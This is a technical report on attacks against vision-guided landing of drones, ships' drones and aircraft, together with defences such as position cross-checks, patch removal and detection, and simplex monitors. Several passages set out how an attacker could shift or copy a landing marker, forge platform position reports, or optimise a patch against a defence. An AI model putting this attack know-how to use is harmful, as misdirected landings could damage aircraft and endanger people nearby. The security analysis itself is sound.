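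The researchers knew the network's parameters, so they could optimise both the patches and where each should appear in the victim's image. During the flight, their software compared the victim's position with the one they wanted it to reach, chose the patch and placement that would bring it closest, and moved the attacking drone accordingly. The victim followed the false person instead of the real one.

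In this attack, the attacker kept measuring the victim's position and adjusting the patch in response. A printed sheet beside a landing pad cannot be adjusted this way. A screen could change its pattern as the drone descended, but nobody seems to have tried this against a drone landing on a real pad.

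## Does it matter whether the pad is fixed, on a vehicle or on a ship?

A drone can detect that someone has moved its marker only if it has independent information about where the marker should be. An operator can survey a fixed pad once and store its coordinates. A pad on a vehicle or ship moves, so the drone has to rely on reports of the pad's position, which may arrive late or come from an attacker.

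### Why motion sensors miss a displaced marker

Let P be the pad's true position, D the marker's displacement and p(t) the drone's position at time t. The camera measures the marker's position relative to the drone:

r(t) = P + D − p(t)

Because D is constant, it does not affect how the measurement changes from one image to the next, so the camera and the motion sensors agree.

An attacker who falsifies the camera image has to make up the marker's motion, which can conflict with the drone's own motion. The image-only attacks on a vehicle-mounted marker in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* are an example.

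A moving pad could make that conflict harder to recognise. PX4 has an experimental mode that estimates the pad's velocity and acceleration as well as its position. In that mode, the software could treat false movement in the images as real movement of the pad. This is an inference from the design, and there seems to be no published test of it.

### Comparing the marker with its surveyed position

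To check a fixed pad, the software can add the camera's measurement r, in ground coordinates, to the drone's satellite position p_sat. The result is the marker's position in the world, which the software compares with the surveyed position s:

gap = |p_sat + r − s|

If the satellite position has an error e and everything else is exact, the gap equals |D + e|.

PX4's experimental Vision Target Estimator already calculates a similar difference, but treats it as a satellite-positioning or waypoint error and corrects for it. PX4's suggested demonstration is to place the landing waypoint 3 to 4 m from the pad in simulation and watch the drone correct towards the pad. If someone moved the marker 3 m from a correct waypoint, the measurements would be the same and the drone would follow the marker.

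The estimator does react to sudden changes in the camera measurements, but an attacker who moves the marker before the drone arrives doesn't cause any. In a test described in PX4's *Vision Target Estimator Deep Dive*, developers added random errors of up to 1 m to the measurements along one axis, and the outlier check repeatedly rejected them.

An alarm for large gaps would be simple to add, but its threshold would be hard to choose. In a real flight without RTK positioning, the estimated offset settled at 0.46 m north–south and 1.18 m east–west, or 1.27 m in total. No attacker was involved, so an alarm set at 1 m would have stopped a good landing.

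### A worked case: a 2 m displacement

According to the US government's *GPS Accuracy*, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 m under open sky, while high-end receivers can be accurate to within a few centimetres in real time. An error of 3 m is therefore a reasonable example for an ordinary receiver, and 0.05 m for an RTK receiver.

Suppose that 95% of the ordinary receiver's errors are within 3 m and follow a normal distribution with no preferred direction. An operator who accepts a false alarm in 5% of landings has to set the threshold at 3 m. A marker displaced by 2 m then triggers the alarm only about 29% of the time. The alarm can miss the displacement because the satellite error points the opposite way or is too small to push the gap over 3 m.

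Averaging the receiver's readings over one descent would hardly help. According to PX4, a consumer receiver's error typically drifts by a few centimetres over tens of seconds, so it is nearly the same at the end of the descent as at the start.

With a satellite error of 0.05 m, other errors determine the threshold. At a height of 10 m, an error of one degree in the camera's direction shifts the marker's computed position by 17 cm. A threshold of 0.3 m would allow for this, and a 2 m displacement would be more than six times as large. One of these errors could still cancel it, if it pointed in the right direction:

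| Source of error | Size that would cancel 2 m |
|---|---|
| Drone's satellite position | 2 m |
| Surveyed pad position | 2 m |
| Camera direction, from 10 m up | About 11° |
| Drone's heading, with the marker 10 m away horizontally | About 11° |
| Delay in the position report, for a pad moving at 5 m/s | 0.4 s |

An RTK receiver that loses its corrections may return to metre-level errors, so the software would have to raise the threshold or suspend the check. The survey of the pad needs to be as accurate as the drone's receiver, because the receiver cannot correct a pad position recorded with a 3 m error. An attacker could also deliberately cause a receiver error by transmitting false satellite signals, or an error in the pad's position by editing the stored coordinates.

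### When the pad is on a vehicle

If the pad moves, the software has to use the platform's reported position instead of a surveyed one. ArduPilot's *Moving Platform Takeoff and Landing (Ships, Trucks, etc.)* describes a beacon that broadcasts the platform's position to a winged drone with lifting rotors. PX4's estimator can also use a satellite receiver mounted on the pad.

The comparison now includes the errors of two receivers. If each has a 95% error radius of 3 m and the errors are independent, the combined radius is 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 m. With the threshold at 4.2 m, the chance of detecting a 2 m displacement falls from 29% to about 16%.

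Moving-baseline RTK largely avoids this problem. According to Trimble's *Moving baseline RTK positioning*, it measures the vector between two moving antennas to within centimetres, even if their absolute positions are less accurate. The check needs only that vector. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026) describes a small drone and a flying carrier that share RTK positions and, near touchdown, combine them with sightings of a marker on the carrier's deck. This system has the data needed for the check but uses them to improve accuracy.

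That precision can be lost if the position is reported late. In a test described on ArduPilot's forum, in *Achieving RTK precise positioning while performing takeoff and landing on a moving ship*, a user put the beacon on a vehicle and saw a noticeable delay in the reported position. Software can compensate if it has the vehicle's speed and the exact time of each measurement.

As a second check, the drone could compare the marker's velocity with the pad's. If an attacker puts a copy of the marker on another vehicle, the two vehicles will eventually move differently, and the drone could detect this even if its position measurements are metres off. A marker displaced on the correct vehicle has nearly the same velocity as the pad, so the drone could detect it only by checking its position.

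Both checks fail if the attacker can forge the platform's report. According to PX4, its estimator uses whatever pad position it receives and cannot detect that a report describes the wrong pad. If the forged report were off by the same 2 m as the marker, neither check would detect the displacement.

The US Navy's Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS) is an example of a system with a protected report. NAVAIR's *Navy receives final JPALS unit delivery* describes it as a ship-relative GPS system for aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Its data link is encrypted and resists jamming, according to RTX's *Landing guidance with pinpoint accuracy*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists a ship motion sensor among the parts of JPALS and the uncrewed MQ-25A among the aircraft the system is meant to support.

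*Optically-Guided Multirotor Autonomous Descent and Landing on a Moving Target* (Dupree, Zhu and Isukapalli, 2021) describes the opposite approach. The drone follows a paper AprilTag and stops using GPS once it has found the tag. After that, false satellite signals cannot mislead the drone, but it also has no satellite position to check the tag against.

### What a ship adds

A ship's deck moves up and down (heave) and tilts from side to side (roll) and from end to end (pitch). *Impact-Aware Model Predictive Control for UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform* (2026) identifies these three motions, especially heave, as the main risks at touchdown. If the deck rises while the drone descends, their speeds add together and the impact can be hard.

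Tilt also complicates the position check. If the ship's antenna is 10 m above the deck, a roll of 8 degrees moves it about 1.4 m sideways relative to the deck. The software has to correct for this, or a genuine marker could appear displaced.

A drone can land on a moving ship without matching the deck's tilt. In *Intelligent Vision-based Autonomous Ship Landing of VTOL UAVs*, Lee, Kalathil and colleagues (2022) copied the procedure of Navy helicopter pilots, who look at a stabilised bar that stays level as the ship rolls. A YOLO network finds the ship and then the bar. At close range, conventional software locates the corners of two green rectangles on the bar and calculates the drone's relative position. Once the drone is within a landing area of 0.35 × 0.35 m, it descends vertically.

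Lee's group tested the system on a 1.22 m square deck that could move in all six directions. The drone made 50 landings while the deck reproduced a scaled-down version of a frigate's motion in very rough seas, and another 50 with up to 8 degrees of roll and 3 degrees of pitch. It landed within the chosen area every time.

The network detected the 1.8 m wide mock ship from about 250 m. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the same detector would detect a 15 m wide ship from only about 2.1 km. The paper gives 17.3 km because it scales the range by the ship's area instead of its width.

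The system does not use GPS for control, which protects it from false satellite signals. But it also has no independent source for the bar's position. Its software checks the lengths and slopes of the rectangles' sides, and a bar moved 2 m sideways would pass those checks. The drone would then presumably land 2 m from the intended point.

Another approach is to wait for a calm period, though waiting uses battery charge. Some forecasting systems use radar measurements of the sea surface to predict a ship's motion minutes ahead. *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (2026) describes a simpler rule from earlier work, in which a drone lands on an uncrewed boat only when the boat's tilt is below 5 degrees.

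*Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (Prachand, Shankar and colleagues, November 2026) describes a drone that can land without waiting for a calm period. A neural network uses the last 40 seconds of deck motion to predict the next six. The software times the descent so that the drone lands when the deck should be near the top of its movement, where its vertical speed is close to zero.

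During the descent, the software repeatedly checks whether the drone has room to brake. If v is the closing speed, v_L the permitted speed at touchdown and a the available braking acceleration, the required distance is

d_stop = (v² − v_L²) / (2a)

With the study's camera settings of v_L = 0.3 m/s and a = 0.7 m/s², a closing speed of 0.8 m/s requires 0.39 m of clearance. With less clearance, the drone climbs back to its hover height and tries again.

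Prachand's group ran 20 landings on a laboratory platform that moved up and down by as much as 0.32 m from its middle position. Ten used an external motion-capture system, and the other ten used the drone's camera with a nested ArUco marker.

| Position source | First attempt | Second attempt | Mean touchdown speed | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 8 | 2 | 0.626 m/s | 12.1 s |
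| Onboard camera | 6 | 4 | 0.656 m/s | 12.3 s |

Every touchdown was slower than the group's 1 m/s limit, measured relative to the deck. But there were only ten camera-guided landings, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The paper's figures for the drone's hover height and the platform's normal height also suggest that each descent began only about 1.2 m above the deck. The platform did not roll or pitch, and the marker stayed visible.

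This system estimates the deck's height by subtracting the marker's measured distance from the drone's own height, so an attacker who falsified that distance could distort the height estimate, the forecast and the braking check. While the drone hovered, a half-size copy of the marker would double the deck's apparent movement. That might cause needless aborts, because the required braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed. A correctly sized marker in the wrong place would rise and fall with the deck, so the forecast would work normally and guide the drone to the wrong spot.

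The marker may also disappear in the last metres. In a real flight over a fixed pad, PX4's developers stopped using the camera 5 m above the target. The drone continued for eight seconds on its corrected satellite position and landed at the centre. A stored waypoint cannot serve as this backup on a ship because the deck moves, so the drone would need continuous position reports from the ship.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of attacks on drones landing on ships, so these risks are inferences from how the systems work. Spray could make an attack harder to recognise, because a marker someone has covered might look like one hidden by water. Repeated aborts would also matter more at sea, where the drone may have nowhere else to land.

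### Who can reach the pad

The attacker's access to the pad may matter as much as the drone's ability to check it. This is also an inference, because no study seems to compare landing places in this way.

Usually, only a crew member, a contractor or someone who had got past the guards could move a marker on a guarded deck. An outsider could instead display a copy of the marker on a nearby boat, but a drone that received a protected report of the ship's position could detect a copy tens of metres away, even with ordinary satellite receivers.

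A customer can place or move a marker in their own yard without trespassing and has plenty of time to do so. The operator may also have no surveyed position to compare with the marker's, especially if the customer chooses where to put it. This applies only to services that use a marker at the delivery address, and Amazon's current drone and Wing's do not appear to use one.

Strangers can cover the marker on a vehicle parked in public or attach a copy. The driver could inspect the marker before each landing, but might not notice a copy shifted by half a metre. Marker authentication could detect a copy, but not a genuine marker that someone had moved.

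A fixed charging dock is easier to protect because the operator can fence it off, watch it with a camera and survey its position precisely. But if the dock is unattended, an attacker who gets past the fence may have hours to work. The position check would then help only if the attacker could not also change the stored coordinates.

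## What protects a landing-pad detector, and what limits the harm when it fails?

The operator of a landing pad can choose what the pad looks like. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed a pad that a neural network finds more easily. Other researchers remove adversarial patches from the image, train the detector to recognise them, or limit what an aircraft can do when its detector is wrong. The evidence on pad design and on limiting the damage comes from simulated landings, while the evidence on patches comes from software that detects or tracks vehicles.

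### Designing the pad for the network

Salman and colleagues optimise a pattern much as an attacker would, but to reduce the network's error instead of increasing it:

δ = argmin over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ), y )

Here x is an image, δ is the pattern added to it, and Δ is the set of patterns the designer allows. The network f has fixed weights, y is the correct output and L is the loss. As in expectation over transformation, the software tries the pattern in many random views. The resulting pattern, which the group calls "unadversarial", looks like bright tie-dye.

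An operator could in principle make such a pad for a commercial drone, because the network stays the same. But the calculation requires the network's parameters or a close substitute, which a manufacturer may not release.

The group tested the idea on a simulated quadcopter with a camera pointing straight down. They took ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and trained it to output the pad's horizontal position instead of a class. The data consisted of 20,000 simulated images from random points in a cone above the pad, a fifth of which the group kept for evaluation. A controller converted the network's output into velocity commands, so this was a closed-loop test. Microsoft's *Unadversarial examples*, a blog post about the research, gives the share of correct landings:

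| Conditions | Standard pad | Unadversarial pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 60% | 100% |
| Denser fog | Failed | Over 70% |

The standard pad was grey and white, so some of the improvement may come from using more vivid colours. Testing a third pad with vivid but unoptimised colours would have shown how much.

The patterns also worked when printed, in a small test with household objects. The group photographed each object from 18 positions, with and without a printed pattern. A classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of the photographs without the pattern and 83% of those with it. For a coffee pot, the figures were 39% and 56%.

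### Why resistance to fog is not resistance to attack

Fog weakens the whole image regardless of the network, while an attacker looks for the change that most harms a particular network and may add a strong signal that competes with the pad. A network that copes with fog could therefore still fail against a patch, and Salman's group did not test an attack on the pad.

The closest evidence comes from an image-classification test in the version published in 2021. Salman and colleagues took patterns designed to help a classifier recognise one class and put them on pictures of another, such as a ship pattern on a picture of a dog. The classifier predicted the picture's class 60.3% of the time and the pattern's class 31.2%. They explain that each pattern had been optimised only on pictures of its own class, whereas an attacker optimises a patch to dominate any background. A deliberate attack would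 probably succeed more than 31.2% of the time.

An unadversarial pad might be harder to hide, because a patch would have to overcome a stronger signal. But the detector might also respond more strongly to a printed copy of it than to a copy of an ordinary pad. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

### Removing the patch

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, treat a patch as an obstruction and try to restore what is behind it. A small neural network processes each camera image before the detector does. They pasted ordinary textures, such as fabric-like patterns, over vehicles in drone photographs and trained the network to reconstruct the originals. The training included no adversarial patches, and the network needs no information about the detector.

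The group tested seven detectors with digital patches that covered 20% of each vehicle's bounding box. Without patches, average precision ranged from 0.54 to 0.61. Adversarial patches lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.20 and hid 84% of the vehicles the detectors had previously found. With the defence, the patches hid 59%.

With the defence on, the adversarial pattern still hid more than the 53% that a plain grey patch hid with no defence. The defence cut the grey patch's figure to roughly 46%, so the pattern's advantage over plain grey fell from 31 percentage points to about 13. The defence removed more than half of what the pattern added, but only about 13% of the harm from covering the vehicle with a plain patch.

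The restoring network has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 7 to 21 million for the detectors, and added about 4% to the processing time per image. In a small physical demonstration, the group photographed toy cars at 1:50 scale from 1 to 6 feet (0.3 to 1.8 m) away, equivalent to 15 to 91 m for real cars. A printed patch hid a car from the detector, and the defence made the car detectable again.

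Pathak and colleagues warn that patterns unlike the training textures will probably get past the defence. A painted landing pad is also a patterned patch on the ground, so a network trained to erase such patches might erase the pad. The risk is greater for an unadversarial pad, because its bright texture resembles an attack. To prevent this, the operator would have to include the real pad in the training images and teach the network to leave it alone.

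### Detecting the patch

*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) describes Ad_YOLO+, a detector that leaves the image unchanged and treats patches as another class of object. It adds a patch-detection layer to YOLOv5x, a large member of the YOLO family. In each training batch, 80% of the images were clean and 20% contained patches. The network learned to mark both the patch and the object under it.

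Ad_YOLO+ was 85.4% accurate on clean images. In simulated vehicle tracking, where software pasted a patch over the target in every frame, its average precision for the target was 71.44%, compared with 8.76% for YOLOv5s, a much smaller network. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of its extra layer. The patches were made using ordinary YOLOv5 models, and in the group's tests, a patch made for one model often worked poorly on another.

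The paper also reports a "provable" accuracy of 74.63%. In this field, the term normally refers to the share of test images for which a mathematical argument rules out every possible patch of a given size:

f( A(p, x, l) ) = y for every allowed patch p and every location l

Here A pastes the patch into image x at location l. A guarantee of this kind would not depend on which patches the researchers tested. But Gu and colleagues report that their provable accuracy falls when the patches come from other image collections, and they give no argument that would establish such a guarantee. The 74.63% is better understood as accuracy measured against the patches they tested.

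Neither Gu's group nor Pathak's reports a test against an attacker who knows the defence and designs an attack to defeat it. Security researchers usually call such an attacker "adaptive", which can cause confusion because Gu and colleagues use the word for a patch that changes size and position to follow its target.

Such an attacker could include the defence in the calculation. If g is the restoring network and f the detector, the attacker would optimise the patch against the two together:

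p* = argmin over p of E[ J( f( g( A(p, x, l, t) ) ), y* ) ]

This is the same objective as for an ordinary patch, with g inserted. Since g is also a neural network, the software can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the result. An attacker would optimise the patch on Ad_YOLO+ itself and add a penalty whenever the network marked it as a patch. The published success rates were therefore measured against attackers who had not prepared for these defences.

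### Limiting what a wrong detection can cause

A simplex architecture is designed to keep a system safe even when its most capable software is wrong. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do everything the main one does. During a landing, it might only have to make the aircraft stop and hover.

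Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, designed such a system for an air taxi. Their monitor uses a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, on the underside of the aircraft. Conventional software, which engineers can analyse completely, looks for sharp changes in slope between neighbouring beams. It checks the spot directly below by calculating

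gap = aircraft altitude − target altitude − measured distance

A gap above a set threshold means something is on the landing target. If the learned software has missed an obstacle in the landing path, the monitor makes the aircraft stop and hover. It waits until there is only just enough room to stop, to give the software time to respond first.

The guarantee covers only obstacles above a certain size. If Δ is the largest angle between neighbouring beams, in degrees, and R is the distance, each face of the obstacle has to measure at least

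s = 2 · Δ · R · π / 180

With beams one degree apart, the guarantee covers a 1 m obstacle from about 29 m away, but a 10 cm obstacle from only 2.9 m. The aircraft also has to descend slowly enough to stop within the detection distance D. If a is the available braking and L the delay before braking starts, the speed limit is

v_max = √( (a·L)² + 2·a·D ) − a·L

The group's worst-case value for a is 1.34 m/s², which allows for wind, a full load and two failed engines. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and D = 29 m, the limit is about 8.5 m/s. The group's aircraft continuously estimates how hard it can brake instead of always assuming the worst case. The estimate averaged 4.25 m/s² in a simulated light wind, which would raise the limit to almost 15 m/s.

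In simulation, this change shortened a landing from a height of 100 m by 34.2%, but it weakens the guarantee. If the available braking suddenly fell to the worst-case value during a descent at 15 m/s, the aircraft would need about 87 m to stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that such a drop could briefly make the aircraft unsafe.

The simulated aircraft never hit an obstacle. It stopped descending when an obstacle was directly below it or 2 m to the side, and landed normally when the obstacle was 3 m to the side. However, the simulation included no neural network. The group assumed that the learned software had missed every obstacle, and gave the aircraft a correct landing target. The guarantee also excludes surfaces that absorb, scatter or transmit laser light, and an attacker might choose such a surface for that reason.

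### The false pad that the monitor accepts

In this design, the learned software chooses the landing target, and the monitor checks only whether the way down is clear. If a patch shifts the target half a metre across level ground, the measured distance still matches the expected one and the descent continues. The monitor would also allow a landing on an empty road. In the rooftop scenario that Burbano's group simulated, it might detect large pieces of debris beside the misleading sign, but it would accept the wrong roof if that roof was clear.

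To prevent this, the monitor would need its own record of where the pad is. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in road vehicles. It lets the safety software use the output of a learned lane detector because that output does not depend on the obstacle detector being supervised. A monitor that took its target from the pad detector it supervises would lack this independence.

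The 2026 paper also notes that the earlier road-vehicle design can slow a vehicle down even when nothing is wrong, and that its only override is a full stop. In the new version, the monitor first sends the learned software the limits it has violated and requests another plan. It orders the safe action only if the second plan also fails the check.

The paper proves that the chosen action is always safe if the checks are sound and a safe action always exists. A stopped car can usually stay where it is, but a hovering drone drains its battery, so hovering eventually stops being safe.

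### What a false alarm costs

| Defence | What it addresses | Onboard computing | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial pad | Fog; no attack tested | Nothing extra | None, because it raises no alarm |
| Patch removal (Pathak and colleagues) | Patches that partly cover an object | About 4% more time per image | Might erase part of the real pad |
| Patch detection (Gu and colleagues) | Patches like those in its training data | 18 images per second on a desktop graphics card | An unnecessary abort, if the drone stops for patches |
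| Simplex monitor (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues) | Missed obstacles, whatever the cause | Conventional software, plus a lidar | An unnecessary stop, possibly until a person helps |

None of these defences detects an exact copy of the pad, which is the problem marker authentication addresses. Patch removal looks the most practical for a small drone's computer, although Pathak's group did not report a flight test. Ad_YOLO+ would probably need a smaller base network than YOLOv5x, which was used in the most accurate of the five versions Gu's group tried.

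The air taxi resumes its landing if the obstacle moves away or the learned software detects it. If the obstacle stays in the landing path and the software still misses it, the aircraft hovers until a person intervenes, perhaps remotely. A small drone at the end of a delivery may not have enough charge to wait. There seems to be no published measurement of how much battery such aborts use.

Suppose a monitor wrongly aborts 5% of landing attempts and the battery allows three attempts. If the errors are independent, all three attempts fail about once in 8,000 landings. But many causes of error persist from one attempt to the next, such as snow on the pad or a slowly drifting satellite-positioning error. In the worst case, every retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, and the drone runs out of attempts once in 20 landings.

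Most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. With one attack per 10,000 landings, a monitor that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 5% of normal landings would raise about 560 alarms for each real attack it caught. The first response should therefore be minor, such as hovering for a few seconds or looking at the pad from another angle. The drone should give up on the pad only if the alarm continues.

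An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose. If a drone refuses to land whenever it detects a patch, anyone with a printed patch can keep it off its pad. The drone might then fall back on an ordinary landing and miss the pad. An operator can avoid this by choosing a backup site in advance and having the drone divert while it still has enough charge to get there.

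## How does a runway look to an approaching aircraft's camera, compared with a pad below a drone?

A landing drone's camera points down at a pad a few metres or tens of metres away. The camera on an approaching aircraft views the runway from kilometres away and almost edge-on, so the runway's length takes up very little of the image. This effect, called foreshortening, largely determines which ground patterns the aircraft's camera can make out.

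### Distance, angle and time in view

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public collection of runway images for training and testing detectors. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which has about 110,000 images from virtual globes and flight simulators. The images cover the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, the start of the part of the runway used for landing. The aircraft descends at an angle of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees and can be up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline.

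The table compares this approach with a drone's descent from 40 m. The runway dimensions come from the simulations in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026). The speeds are round figures, and 70 m/s (136 knots) is typical of an airliner.

| | Drone above a pad | Aircraft on approach |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40 m to 1 m | 6,000 m to 280 m |
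| Angle between line of sight and ground | About 90° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Target | Pad 0.5 to 1 m wide | Runway 50 m wide and 3 km long |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 70 m/s |
| Time in view | About 40 s | About 80 s |
| Growth of the target in the image | 40 times | 21 times |

An approaching aircraft's view of a runway differs from a drone's view of its pad mainly in distance and angle. The aircraft also has the runway in view for longer than the drone has its pad, and a light aircraft flying at half the speed would have it in view for twice as long.

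### How much ground one pixel covers

For a camera that looks straight down from height h, with a focal length of f pixels, the ground sample distance is

g = h / f

From 10 m up with f = 1,000, a 1 m pattern spans 100 × 100 pixels.

For a runway, the height gives way to the slant range R, which is the straight-line distance from the camera to the point it sees. Across the runway, the ground is at right angles to the line of sight, so

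g_across = R / f

Along the runway, the camera sees the ground at a grazing angle γ. A strip of length d appears only as long as d · sin γ, so each pixel covers more ground:

g_along = R / (f · sin γ)

When γ is 3 degrees, sin γ is 0.052, so a pixel covers 19 times as much ground along the runway as across it. The ratio is 32 at 1.8 degrees and 11 at 5.2 degrees.

At 3 km with f = 4,000, a pixel covers 0.75 m across the runway and 14.3 m along it, so a 10 m square spans about 13 × 0.7 pixels. At 500 m, a pixel covers 0.125 × 2.4 m, and the same square spans about 80 × 4 pixels. These formulas hold only for small areas, because the grazing angle changes along the length of a runway.

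### What disappears and what remains

Sandesh Shrestha's group simulated a 2 m patch that was 36 pixels wide from 40 m above. On this approach, a patch of that size would be about 16 pixels wide and 0.8 pixels tall at 500 m, so its texture would blend into a single row of pixels.

A larger pattern could compensate, but to fill 32 × 32 pixels at 3 km, it would have to be 24 m wide and about 460 m long. It would also look stretched or squashed to an aircraft approaching at a different angle.

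The runway itself remains visible because it is so long. From 3 km before the threshold, the example runway is 67 pixels wide at the near end, 33 pixels wide at the far end and about 115 pixels tall. Each side edge crosses all of these pixel rows, so software can combine many imprecise measurements of the same line. If each measurement were accurate to within half a pixel and the errors were independent, a line fitted to 100 rows would give the edge's average position to within about 0.05 pixels.

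Edges also remain useful close to the runway, when its near corners leave the frame. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained a network to find a runway's four corners, four boundary lines and centreline. They used real photographs taken from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it. Calculating a pose requires at least three features, and the network located at least three accurately in 99.3% of test images, compared with 71.3% for a version that looked only for corners. The group did not calculate the aircraft's position, so detecting the lines may not make that calculation more accurate.

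Long shapes can also mislead a detector. When Fritsch and colleagues tested a general line detector for comparison, it picked up unwanted lines from a taxiway beside the runway. An attacker targeting a distant camera would find a false edge or threshold more useful than a finely textured patch.

### Camera resolution and image size

The focal length in pixels depends on both the lens and the sensor, and varies widely between studies. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so f = 512 / tan 30° = 887 pixels. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues calculated focal lengths of 3,408 and 3,507 pixels for the two image axes in the first version of LARD.

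| Camera | Focal length, pixels | 10 m square at 3 km, pixels | Width of a 50 m runway at 6 km, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARD 2.0 | 887 | 3 × 0.2 | 7 |
| First LARD version | About 3,450 | 12 × 0.6 | 29 |
| Worked example | 4,000 | 13 × 0.7 | 33 |
| Simulation by Bruvik and colleagues | About 7,350 | 25 × 1.3 | 61 |

Software often shrinks the image before passing it to the network. Shrinking by a factor of k loses as much detail as dividing the focal length by k. Cropping avoids this loss because it discards the surroundings and keeps the original pixels. Ferreira and colleagues trained a corner-finding network on whole images and on crops around the runway, with the same input size. Its average precision was 88.2% with whole images and 94.6% with crops.

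In 2021, the Swiss avionics company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration flight-tested a landing system that also uses a crop. One network finds the runway in the full image, and a second extracts the runway's geometry from the cropped area. The crop keeps any pattern beside the runway as well as the runway itself, so the second network may receive detail that the first did not.

Close to the runway, preprocessing can remove the extra detail gained by approaching. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) cropped images of about 3,000 × 2,000 pixels to 224 × 224. If the runway did not fit, they repeatedly shrank the image by half until it did. With the example camera, this shrinking would begin about 900 m from the threshold. From then on, a pattern a fifth as wide as the runway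 could span at most about 45 of the network's input pixels.

### Blur and haze

The aircraft's forward motion causes little blur around the point it is flying towards, because that point hardly moves in the image. Rotation causes more blur. If the nose pitches at 2 degrees per second during a 0.005-second exposure, the image shifts by 4,000 × 0.035 × 0.005 = 0.7 pixels. At 3 km, that smears the image over 10 m of ground along the runway. The same rotation to the left or right would smear it over only half a metre across the runway.

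Haze reduces contrast with distance. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, then

contrast at distance R = original contrast × 0.05^(R / V)

With 10 km visibility, a runway keeps about 17% of its contrast when the aircraft's camera is 6 km away, 41% at 3 km and 86% at 500 m. A pad seen by a drone 10 m above it keeps almost all of its contrast. Haze weakens both runway edges and attack patterns, but software can combine many pixels along an edge and only a few across a small pattern.

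The LARD 2.0 images show only clear weather, so results based on them provide little evidence about fog. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examined what a network trained on these images had learned. They separated features of the runway's geometry from features of "style", such as haze and colour, and found that the network's final layer relied almost entirely on the geometric features. This suggests that changes in style should affect the network less, but they inferred the two categories from differences between image sources, not from images with measured haze.

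### How much flying time remains

For a pattern with cells of width c, the camera reaches the limit of one pixel per cell at a distance of c · f if the cells are measured across the runway, and c · f · sin γ if they are measured along it. Dividing the distance by the aircraft's speed gives the time left before it reaches the pattern. The table assumes f = 4,000, a 3-degree approach at 70 m/s, and a pattern at the point the aircraft is flying towards.

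| Cell size | Visible across the runway from | Time left | Visible along the runway from | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 400 m | 6 s | 21 m | 0.3 s |
| 1 m | 4,000 m | 57 s | 209 m | 3 s |
| 10 m | Whole approach | Over 80 s | 2,090 m | 30 s |

A pattern of 1 m squares would therefore look like a row of vertical stripes for most of the approach, and the camera would resolve the squares only in the last three seconds. If the software shrank the image by a factor of four, it would resolve them for less than one second. A drone descending at 1 m/s with f = 1,000 can resolve 1 cm cells from 10 m up, ten seconds before it lands.

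These are upper limits. Blur and haze shorten them, and a network may need several pixels per cell before the pattern affects its output.

### Could a change of a few pixels be enough?

Foreshortening makes a pattern harder to see, but it also leaves the detector with fewer pixels, so a pattern that slightly shifted one detected corner might cause a large position error.

The geometry supports this concern. If software calculates distance from a runway of width W, an error of one pixel in the measured width changes the distance by about

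ΔR = R² / (f · W)

With the example camera, this error for the 50 m runway is 45 m at 3 km but only 1.25 m at 500 m. With the LARD 2.0 focal length, it is about 200 m at 3 km. The example camera's error at 3 km is 1.5% of the distance, similar to the 2% for a drone 10 m above a 0.5 m marker, but the aircraft's error is 45 m and the drone's is 0.2 m.

Calculating the full pose is harder still. When the runway is seen almost head-on, a change in the aircraft's distance moves the runway's corners in nearly the same way as a change in pitch, so the software can confuse the two. Bruvik and colleagues calculated error bounds for four corners with random errors of about one pixel. At 2 km, the bound along the approach was over 700 m, or below 140 m if another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. The bounds cover rare cases, including one badly misplaced corner that a consistency check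 misses, so they don't represent typical errors. Using 30 points instead of four reduced the bound at 1 km from over 400 m to below 26 m.

Ordinary errors are smaller but still large. In tests on two runways, Ferreira and colleagues found average distance errors of about 460 to 960 m when their network located the corners, and 60 to 130 m when they used the true corners. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) reports a median position error, on 1,000 images from LARD 2.0, of about 200 m with detected corners and 70 m with true ones.

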